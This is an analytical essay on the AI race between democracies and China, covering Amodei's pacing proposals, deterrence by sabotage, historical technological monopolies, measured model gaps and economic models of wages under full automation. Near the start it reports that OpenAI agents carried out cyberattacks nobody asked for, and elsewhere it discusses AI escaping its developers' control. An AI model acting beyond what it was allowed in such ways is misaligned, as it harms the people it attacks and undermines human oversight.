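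Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both that democracies should lead in AI and that AI progress should slow. In 2024 he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" (quoted in Katzke and Futerman). In January 2026, Semafor reported, he wrote that democracies must outpace autocracies but move carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. By September he was calling for slower progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026), he gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He proposed first placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. He argued that the United States could do this without losing its lead.

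The leaders of OpenAI and xAI agreed with Anthropic chief Dario Amodei's call for an AI slowdown, while President Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. He proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days, Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

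In the example with companies A and B, a 14-day wait by A alone would cut its eventual lead from 60 months to about 56, and a 90-day wait would cut it to about 33. If B had to wait equally long, A would lose nothing. American companies might therefore accept a legal rule that none of them would adopt alone, but such a rule would not bind Chinese companies. Leavy (2026) makes this point in the title of his article, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The example probably exaggerates how much of its lead A would lose, because one new model is unlikely to make research ten times faster than its predecessor did. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects instead that 14 days is far too short to make development safe.

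A more basic objection is that nobody has shown how a slightly better model would bring military dominance. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks why a lead in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics. He also asks why anyone would expect the United States to keep control of an AI powerful enough to make those irrelevant. People who think a lead would be decisive can answer the first question only by arguing that AI progress will speed up enormously, but that argument makes the second question harder to answer.

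### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to attack any project that seems close to a strategic monopoly, because its AI could either escape control and endanger every state or stay under control and let its owner dominate the others. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. Missile strikes would be a later option. Building data centres underground would take several extra years and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

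*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable by explaining in advance what they would attack and how, keeping data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections. AI inspectors might eventually confirm that a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

The main difficulty is knowing when to strike. A missile launch is visible, but a breakthrough in AI research could happen on chips that a company already owns, and A's whole gain in the earlier example takes six months. A state that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion it may start a war over an ordinary commercial project. Secrecy is also a problem for the proposal. Hendrycks and colleagues favour cyberattacks that look like ordinary training failures, because these cause little diplomatic trouble, but a threat deters only people who know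 about it. A state could warn its rival in advance, but the rival would then know what to protect.

### The case against racing

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence are also reasons not to race. These assumptions are that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. If so, an American project would threaten China's survival, and China might attack the project. The developer would also be more likely to lose control of the AI, because a decisive advantage probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop safeguards. Finally, the few people who controlled such an AI could overpower their own country's institutions and end the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

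They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0 (their printed table appears to reverse these two figures, but the text makes the order clear). With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be more than one in two. If racing alone were worth more than 10, each state would do best to race no matter what the other did, which is the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of a race usually describe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also rejects that description, partly because racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

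States that fear losing control of a superintelligence might still race to build one if they distrust each other. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it will build. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the chance of China building one falls below 10 percent, so the argument depends heavily on whether countries can check what their rivals are doing.

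Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail because each side would suspect the other of secret work. Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That was more plausible in 2024, when people imagined a government project in the desert, than it is in late 2026. The research that now seems most likely to lead to superintelligence happens inside commercial companies, alongside the development of ordinary products. An inspector could probably find the data centres, but would also have to know what the company was using them for.

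## What past and present technological leads have been worth

Past technological leads have varied widely in value, though models of an AI race assume that the winner's lead will be worth a great deal. The closest precedent for AI is probably the American monopoly on nuclear weapons, which also began with a research project.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The monopoly lasted four years and six weeks, and for most of that time America had very few bombs.

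| Year | American bombs | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | First test; Hiroshima and Nagasaki |
| 1946 | 9 | Moscow rejects an American plan for international control |
| 1947 | 13 | |
| 1948 | 50 | Soviet blockade of West Berlin begins |
| 1949 | 170 | First Soviet test |
| 1950 | 299 | Soviet Union has about 5 bombs |

None of the 13 atomic bombs the United States had in 1947 was ready to use. A team of 39 people needed about two days to assemble one, and only around 30 bombers could carry one.

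Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The case for preventive war, as the political scientist George Quester sets it out in *Nuclear monopoly*, was that fighting early with primitive bombs would avoid a later war in which both sides had hydrogen bombs. According to Blackwell's review, *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, Quester's list of advocates begins with the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wanted to threaten the Soviet Union with war before it had the bomb, and would have carried out the threat. The list also includes Winston Churchill, the mathematician John von Neumann and General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project. The idea was also widespread among military planners, though the historian Gentile notes that they were often cryptic about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

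Quester concludes that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. He also thinks such a war would have been far from a permanent solution, because scientists everywhere would still have known that a bomb was possible.

But the United States never had a plan of attack that was likely to work, so we can't know whether it would have held back if it had. In May 1949 a committee of American officers studied a plan for an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from overrunning western Europe.

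The monopoly did little for American diplomacy either. Gregg Herken's history *The winning weapon* (1988) uses official documents to explain why diplomats could not use the monopoly to win Soviet concessions. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin, the United States sent bombers to Britain, but none could carry an atomic bomb. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet invasion of western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin wanted one. Even a much larger arsenal did not bring dominance. In 1953 the United States had more than 1,100 nuclear weapons, roughly ten times as many as the Soviet Union, and it still accepted a stalemate in Korea.

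Spying shortened the American nuclear monopoly, probably by one or two years. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the American project, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy of it. The Soviet Union tested a lighter and more powerful design of its own in 1951, which suggests roughly when it would have had a bomb without him. Fuchs also passed on production figures for plutonium and uranium, which would have helped Moscow work out how small the American arsenal was.

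Truman's advisers wrongly predicted that a Soviet bomb was a generation away, according to *The winning weapon*. Groves expected it to take up to 20 years, partly because the United States and Britain were buying up the world's best uranium ore. But the Soviet Union took uranium from defeated Germany and found more in eastern Europe. American controls on AI chip exports to China depend on a similar hope that a rival who knows what to build will lack the materials.

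A lead in superhuman AI could be worth more than the nuclear monopoly. Atomic bombs could destroy a city, but they couldn't govern it or help design better bombs. AI might speed up its own improvement and disable an enemy's defences without killing many people. If Quester is right that horror at mass killing kept America from exploiting its monopoly, a democracy would find it much easier to approve an attack that killed few people.

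Other differences would make an AI lead worth less. The Soviet Union could not retaliate with nuclear weapons in 1948, but both Russia and China could now. The United States also needed more than three years to build a sizeable arsenal, whereas an AI developer might have only a few months to turn a better model into usable power. Theft would also be more damaging, because a thief who copied a finished AI model could run it at once, given enough chips, while the Soviet Union took four years to turn the description Fuchs supplied into a bomb.

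### When technology brought conquest

In the First Opium War (1839–1842), Britain defeated China, a country of about 400 million people, with a force of at most about 20,000 soldiers and sailors. Its iron steamship *Nemesis* could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against the wind. Many Chinese soldiers had bows, spears or matchlock muskets, which European armies had abandoned more than a century earlier.

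Technology explains much of Britain's victory in the First Opium War. Britain won even though disease killed more than 400 of the troops who occupied the island of Chusan in 1840. Organisation also helped, because Britain could draw on troops from India, while some Chinese commanders sent their emperor false reports of success. In 1842 the British captured Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut off grain shipments to Beijing. China then gave up Hong Kong, opened five ports to British trade and paid 21 million silver dollars, but it did not come under British rule.

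The Spanish conquest of Mexico depended less on technology. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, with steel, guns and horses. By the time he besieged the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1521, tens of thousands of Indigenous allies were fighting on his side, many of them from the rival state of Tlaxcala. Smallpox had already killed many of the city's people, including its ruler.

Africa shows more clearly how much disease mattered. Europeans had guns and ocean-going ships there from the fifteenth century, but for about 400 years they held little beyond the coast in most of the tropics, largely because malaria and yellow fever killed them so quickly. They conquered most of the continent in the late nineteenth century, after quinine had reduced deaths from malaria and steamboats and machine guns had increased their advantage. Even then, an African state could close the gap by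 buying weapons. Ethiopia imported modern rifles and defeated an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896.

These technological gaps were far longer than a few months. Peoples in Europe and Asia had been working iron for roughly 3,000 years when Cortés reached Mexico, where nobody made iron tools. Even with the tenfold speed-up in the earlier example, a six-month lead in AI would equal only five years of progress at the old pace, not much longer than the nuclear monopoly lasted. This comparison may understate the value of an AI lead, though, because five years of AI progress at the pace of the 2020s changes far more than five years of musket development did.

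The conquerors had also already built their ships and guns, whereas an AI developer would still have to manufacture any weapons it designed. Its rivals would be safer than the Aztecs in that they could threaten its home territory, but they could also be divided. Cortés could win without being stronger than everyone in Mexico because he was useful to enough of the Aztecs' enemies. A country with better AI might similarly gain allies by sharing it.

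### Spreading a technology instead of inventing it

An ordinary commercial shipyard in Birkenhead built the *Nemesis*. Britain could make such ships because skill with iron had spread through its economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that countries became dominant more through this kind of spread than by being first with an invention. His theory is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry.

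The usual account says that a country rises by nearly monopolising innovation in a few fast-growing industries, such as cotton textiles in Britain's case. Ding told ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* that Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands more because iron machinery and mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines.

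If AI follows this pattern, a country whose best models are a few months behind could still gain more from AI than the leader by getting it into factories, hospitals and government offices sooner. Ding told The Wire China that the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. But China is ahead in some kinds of adoption, and installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

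Self-improving AI might not follow the pattern. Steam engines could not design better steam engines or train mechanics, but AI might improve itself and help companies adopt it. The inventor could then lead in both invention and adoption. A military advantage might not need wide adoption, since an army could use a new cyberweapon before the rest of the economy had changed. Ding's evidence comes from industrial revolutions that took decades, so it is more convincing about long-term economic power than about what a six-month military lead would allow.

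### The gaps between countries in 2026

A lead in time is the number of months the follower takes to reach a level the leader has reached. For example, China's DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in December 2025. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so DeepSeek was at least seven months behind. By this method, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

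Researchers also compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the two comparisons overlap. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated DeepSeek V4 on nine benchmarks, including two that developers could not have trained on. NDTV reported on a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several estimates, including one for hacking ability.

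| Comparison | Source | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| China behind US, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| DeepSeek V4 behind US, May 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Open behind closed, January–May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| Open behind closed, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute, in NDTV | 4–7 months |
| Open behind closed in hacking, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

The percentage gap between Chinese and American models' test scores does not show how long China will take to catch up. In December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 5 percent below GPT-5.2, OpenAI's newest model, on Epoch's index, but was still more than half a year behind. Some reports make the gap sound much smaller by giving it as a percentage. The Next Web puts it at 2.7 percent, citing Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3 percent.

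The size of a measured lead also depends on the choice of tests. When the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, its own results showed the model beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Developers can choose which results to publish and can tune a model to tests whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

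In October 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) rebuilt its Intelligence Index, a combined score from several benchmarks, so that 60 percent of it came from tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open-weight models grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap counted Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best open model, although its weights had not yet been released. Among models that people could download, the gap was 26 points. Harder tests may account for some of the increase, since the new index also replaced several easier benchmarks.

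The gap in computing power is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 percent in 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory chips. China also uses imported chips, some of them smuggled. Chinese companies have stayed within months of the leaders despite this shortage, but the shortage would matter more if AI researchers needed large amounts of computing power for experiments.

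A model several months behind can also be good enough to do damage. In October, Epoch researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, to study security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. So a leader in hacking ability would have to do much more than break into ordinary software to gain an advantage that its rivals did not soon share.

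### Google's return to the front

American companies are closer to one another, and their order changes often. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it led OpenAI's GPT-5.1 by three points on Artificial Analysis's index, The Decoder reported. Google's next large model led by four points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. Google then released no larger model for more than seven months. By August 2026 it was about 15 points behind and had no model in the top 15, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

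Google caught up within weeks. On 30 September its Gemini 4 Argon matched OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and scored 23 points above Google's last large model (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Four weeks later Gemini 4 Carbon put Google first again, with 59 points (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). That lead lasted less than three weeks. By 17 November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The next day Google's Gemini 4 Neon came third with 61 points, one point behind OpenAI (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

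Differences this small mean little. On the same index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, so the amount of computing a customer pays for can matter far more than which leading company made the model. Other benchmarks also rank the models differently. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They called Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated. Their company, SemiAnalysis, had earlier argued that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier developer.

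Tadepalli treats Google's return as evidence against the idea that a lead locks rivals out. Google DeepMind's published results on automating research look closer to OpenAI's than to METR's description of Anthropic, so Google apparently caught up without an acceleration like Anthropic's.

This is good evidence about 2026, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did nearly all the research. If a company three months ahead doubles its pace of progress, it gains only another three months' worth before its rival does the same, and one good release could make up the difference. A tenfold speed-up would leave a much larger gap to close. Google is also an unusually strong follower, with its own chips, a large research staff and enormous revenue from other businesses. Its recovery does not show that a smaller company, or one short of chips, could do the same.

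Public rankings also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. Suppose one company finishes a model in January, another finishes an equally good one in June, and both release them in July. The rankings would show a tie, although the first company had been using its model for research for five months longer. Such delays are plausible, because companies already limit access to new models. *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026) reports that when Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, it offered the model first to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

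Tadepalli thinks the closing of the gap between public models is informative even if Google's internal models are still behind. How informative depends on whether companies hold their models back for similar lengths of time, and they do not publish enough to show this.

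## Economic models of work when machines can do every task

Even a close race between AI companies would not protect workers from cheap machine labour. But economists have heard many warnings of mass unemployment, and usually reply that automation removes particular tasks without reducing the total amount of work for people.

The British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment caused by people finding ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it, and he called it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, and suggested people might share the remaining work in fifteen-hour weeks.

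Most people took higher incomes instead of so much leisure. In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the economist David Autor calculated that an average American could match the average income of 1915 by working about 17 weeks a year. He gives two main reasons why work has not run out. Automating some steps of a job makes the remaining human steps more valuable, and cheaper production leaves people with money to spend on other things. Cash machines, for example, reduced the number of tellers per American bank branch by more than a third between 1988 and 2004. They also made branches cheaper to run, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent, with some help from deregulation. The total number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, although their share of the workforce fell.

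The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo model production as a set of tasks, each done by either people or machines. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which they call the displacement effect. Creating new tasks for people has the opposite effect, which they call reinstatement. Suppose buyers spend equally on each of 100 tasks and people do 60 of them. The labour share (the fraction of national income paid to workers) is then 60 percent. If machines take over ten of those 60 tasks, the labour share drops to 50 percent, though total wages still rise if the machines increase output by more than 20 percent. If companies then invent ten new tasks that only people can do, people do 60 of 110 tasks and the labour share recovers to about 55 percent.

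### Horses and tractors

This recovery happens only if the new tasks go to people rather than machines. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly recombine old mental operations. Writing instructions for AI, or prompt engineering, was a new job, but it consists of deciding what you want, writing, reading and judging the result. A machine that could already do each of these could do the new job as soon as the job appeared.

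The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief predicted in *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983) that people would become less important in production, just as horses had become less important in farming until tractors replaced them all. Before tractors, new technology had long created work for horses. Railways put long-distance coaches out of business, but horses then had more goods and passengers to carry to and from stations. The number of American horses and mules rose sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to a passage by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*.

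The internal combustion engine could do nearly all of a horse's jobs. American farms had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920, 14.5 million in 1940 and 3.3 million in 1958 (Csorba, 1959, *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*). In one study from the American South, using a tractor instead of mules cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half. Hay became cheaper as tractors spread, but the value of a horse's work fell faster than the cost of keeping the horse.

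Leontief's warning about workers was premature. American unemployment was above 10 percent when he wrote about this in September 1982, and he thought it was rising from one business cycle to the next. As Timothy Taylor points out on his blog, Conversable Economist (2016), the rate later fell and stayed low for long periods. That is good evidence against Leontief's timing, but weaker evidence about the effects of machines that can do every task, because the computers of the 1980s were no more a general substitute for people than railways were for horses.

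A better objection is that horses could not own tractors or vote. Leontief himself made the point about voting in an earlier article, *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), where he wrote that "human beings are not horses" and proposed shorter working weeks and more income support. He thought wage cuts would only delay automation, because the machines would keep improving, and that in many jobs even very low-paid workers could not compete.

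### Comparative advantage and the wage ceiling

Some economists answer the horse comparison with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. AI would have limited computing power, so it might be worth leaving some work to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, discuss a common version of this argument in which AI still finds it useful to trade with people, even though people are to AI as ants are to people.

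Comparative advantage guarantees that people will have some work to sell, but not that it will pay a wage they can live on. If a machine can do an hour of someone's work for $2, no employer has a reason to pay that person more than about $2 an hour, however well the job used to pay.

Even the job that suits people best may pay very little. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write ten reports or answer four customers, while a person can write one report or answer two customers. People have a comparative advantage in answering customers. But if the machine costs $2 an hour, it answers each customer for 50 cents, so a person can earn at most $1 an hour answering customers, or 20 cents an hour writing reports. Cheap machines would also make many goods cheaper, but people on these wages might still be unable to afford housing and food, which need land and energy that AI companies may also want.

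The ceiling on wages would be much higher if computing power were scarce. If machine time cost $100 an hour because it was valuable for other work, the person answering customers could earn up to $50. Autor, who is optimistic about work, accepts that no economic law guarantees every adult a living.

### Korinek and Suh: wages rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs to do them, and assume machines can do every task below a rising threshold. In their model, output depends on all the tasks, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

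Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, L the number of workers and K the amount of capital, which includes computers and robots. One unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker would. Workers earn more than units of capital only while

Φ < K ÷ (K + L)

Each automated task gets K/Φ units of capital, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − Φ) workers. As Φ rises, capital per automated task falls and the number of workers per remaining task grows. The two are equal at the threshold. Beyond it, some workers have to take tasks that machines also do, so a worker earns only what a unit of capital earns. With ten units of capital per worker, the economy reaches the threshold when machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Wages can therefore collapse while people still have work that no machine can do.

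The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to this case, with a fixed amount of capital and an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. The wage is 1 when machines do no tasks.

| Tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 80% | 9.6 | 3.7 | 38% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
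| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises wages at first because plentiful machines take over some tasks and people can concentrate on the others. Later it lowers wages because too many people compete for the few tasks left.

In reality investors would build more machines as machines became more useful, which would make workers scarcer relative to capital. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds compared with investment. If some tasks always remain for people, wages keep rising as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks more slowly than capital grows in the long run. With Korinek and Suh's numbers, wages keep rising if that share shrinks by less than 18 percent a year, and they grow fastest if it shrinks by 9 percent. These figures are favorable to workers because capital in the model eventually grows by 18 percent a year. If capital grew by 3 percent, the limit would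 be 3 percent. If machines become able to do every task, wages collapse no matter how much people invest.

Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios:

| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Grow steadily, by about 2 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
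| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with some always left | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The model's starting values give a labour share of 66 percent, similar to that of a modern economy. The collapse leaves wages about 64 percent below their starting level.

In one extension of the model, production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and wages eventually collapse even in the business-as-usual scenario. If the fixed resource earns a tenth of national income, wages peak after about ten years. In another extension, AI speeds up technological progress, and wages can grow again after the collapse because each worker and machine produces more. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely, but they did not combine them in one model.

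### Restrepo: wages tied to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, looks at the long run, after AI can do all valuable work and the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, shows that the wage for any skill used in automated work approaches

wage = A × CEU

Here A is the output gained from one more unit of compute, and CEU ("compute-equivalent units") is the compute needed to replace a person with that skill in the most computationally demanding work they can do. If it takes 1,000 units to replace an engineer and each unit adds 5 cents of output an hour, the engineer earns $50 an hour. If better algorithms cut that to 40 units, the engineer's wage falls to $2 an hour.

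The labour share can be no larger than the human share of all computing power, counting each person as the computing power needed to do their work. The number of people stays roughly fixed while compute grows, so this limit approaches zero, though it might take a long time to matter. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 calculations a second for a human brain, and 10^21 for all the economy's computers in about 2023. At the lower brain estimate, eight billion brains would have 80,000 times as much computing power as those computers, and compute would have to double about 16 times before the limit fell to one half. At the higher estimate, it would have to double about 23 times. But AI might need far less compute than a brain to do a person's job, in which case the labour share would fall much sooner.

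Comparative advantage does not stop AI from taking over essential work, which Restrepo calls "bottleneck" work. Energy production and science are his likely examples. If only people did an essential task, their fixed numbers would hold back the whole economy, so AI eventually does it too, and the cost of using AI sets the task's price. People may keep some "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or crafts, because the economy can grow without more of it. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo claims only that much of today's work may never be. Pay for supplementary work would also stay below the cost of the compute that could replace it, since otherwise someone would automate it.

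Restrepo also proves that total wages are no lower after AGI than before, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. In the proof, workers could set up a zone without AI and produce what they always did, so employers outside must pay them at least that much to keep them. But the proof assumes that the economy before AGI has no compute and that people need no other scarce resources to produce things. Real workers would need land, energy and equipment, and might have to outbid AI companies for them.

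The two models agree on the final wage. In Korinek and Suh's model one unit of capital replaces one worker, so CEU is 1 and Restrepo's formula gives a wage of A, the same wage they find after the collapse. The first and last rows of the wage table show that this is also the wage in an economy with no automation. Restrepo compares the final wage with that starting point, whereas Korinek and Suh compare it with the much higher wages people earn once machines have taken over some of the work. Anyone with a job today already earns those higher wages, so Restrepo's guarantee is less reassuring than it seems.

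The models also differ in how they reach full automation. Restrepo finds that total wages rise smoothly if compute is scarce throughout the transition, because companies automate a task only when they have enough compute to make it worthwhile. If compute is plentiful and algorithms hold automation back, the pay of people with a particular skill can drop suddenly when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

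### Four outcomes that people call mass unemployment

Warnings of mass unemployment often combine four outcomes. People may look for work and fail to find it, which is the usual meaning of unemployment. They may leave the labour force, for example by retiring early or giving up the search. They may keep working for lower wages. Or labour's share of income may fall, which can happen even while every worker gets a raise. In the wage table, as machines go from doing 50 percent of tasks to 70 percent, the wage rises by 41 percent while the labour share drops from 91 to 65 percent.

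Both models assume that wages fall until employers want to hire everyone, so neither predicts unemployment in the usual sense. A person whose work is worth $1 an hour has a job at $1 an hour. With a minimum wage of $15, that person would be unemployed. Without a minimum wage, many people would stop looking for work if they could live on a pension, benefits or a relative's income. The same machines could therefore lead to very different unemployment rates in two countries, and a low rate would not show that workers were doing well.

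Working less can also be a sign of prosperity. The average working week in American manufacturing fell from 67 hours in 1870 to 42 in the mid-1940s while pay rose. Leontief called this "voluntary" technological unemployment, and worried that later job losses would be involuntary because the working week had stopped getting shorter.

### What could keep human work valuable

AI might learn to do office work long before robots can do most physical work. Jobs such as plumbing and nursing would then become more valuable, for the reason Autor gives, but former office workers would also compete for them. Autor cites a study of American estate agents which found that when house prices rose, so many people joined the occupation that average pay did not increase. Robots also take time to build, and Korinek and Suh show that after a sudden advance, people may keep doing newly automatable tasks until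 investors have built enough of the right machines, although workers' wages fall as the machines arrive.

Some customers may want a person even when a machine does the job better. The $2 ceiling does not apply to this work, because a machine cannot provide what these customers want. The horses that still work mostly have jobs of this kind, such as racing and giving rides. Restrepo doubts that the preference would survive a large enough difference in quality. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". The preference seems more likely to last for live performance, where the performer is much of what the audience pays for. But if most other work disappeared, many people would compete to provide such services, and their pay would depend on how much the owners of the machines wanted to spend.

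Laws could also reserve work for people. Korinek and Suh mention judges, lawmakers and priests as "nostalgic jobs" that society might keep human. If there were enough of these jobs, labour would stay scarce and wages would keep growing. Korinek and Suh also simulated a government that slows automation to raise wages. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government does not need to act until year 14, and wages then grow instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all it could have had. The government might achieve more with a smaller sacrifice by letting automation continue and sharing the proceeds.

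### Ownership and taxes

Wages can collapse without making people poor. In the wage table, when machines go from doing 70 percent of tasks to doing all of them, the wage falls from 4.7 to 1, but output per worker rises from 7.2 to 11. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, everyone's income would rise by about half.

Suppose instead that one worker in ten owns all the capital. Each of the other nine lives on wages alone, so their income falls from 4.7 to 1, while each owner's rises from about 30 to 101. A 37 percent tax on income from capital, paid out equally to everyone, would bring the other nine back to 4.7 each. The owners would still have more than twice their original income. This assumes the tax does not discourage investment. That is optimistic, because growth in these models depends on people building more machines.

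Autor describes models by Jeffrey Sachs, Laurence Kotlikoff and others in which later generations are worse off. A sudden rise in robot productivity enriches the older people who own the robots, but the young earn less, and some cannot borrow enough to pay for their education. A suitable tax on capital could make everyone better off, so Autor attributes the danger more to bad government than to technology. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating compute as a public resource, like land, and distributing the income from it.

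Either policy requires a government with legal authority over the owners. A country that buys its AI from foreign companies would have few owners to tax, and might lose its workers' wages without gaining the income from the machines. Even if the owners live in the country, the payments would depend on voters keeping enough political power to demand them.

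## Evidence on jobs from payrolls and workplace experiments

The models above concern machines that can do every task, which nobody has built. In May 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a prediction that is much easier to check, about nearer and more limited AI. He told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years, or by May 2030 at the latest.

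American unemployment was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). That somewhat understates joblessness, because people who stop looking for work do not count as unemployed, and the labour force had shrunk by a million in a year. But counting that million as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6 percent, in a labour force of about 170 million. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Amodei's framing had shifted considerably by then, according to Fortune (2026).

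Amodei could still be right. American unemployment rose by more than five percentage points between 2007 and 2009, so it could reach 10 percent before May 2030. So far, it has not begun to rise toward that level.

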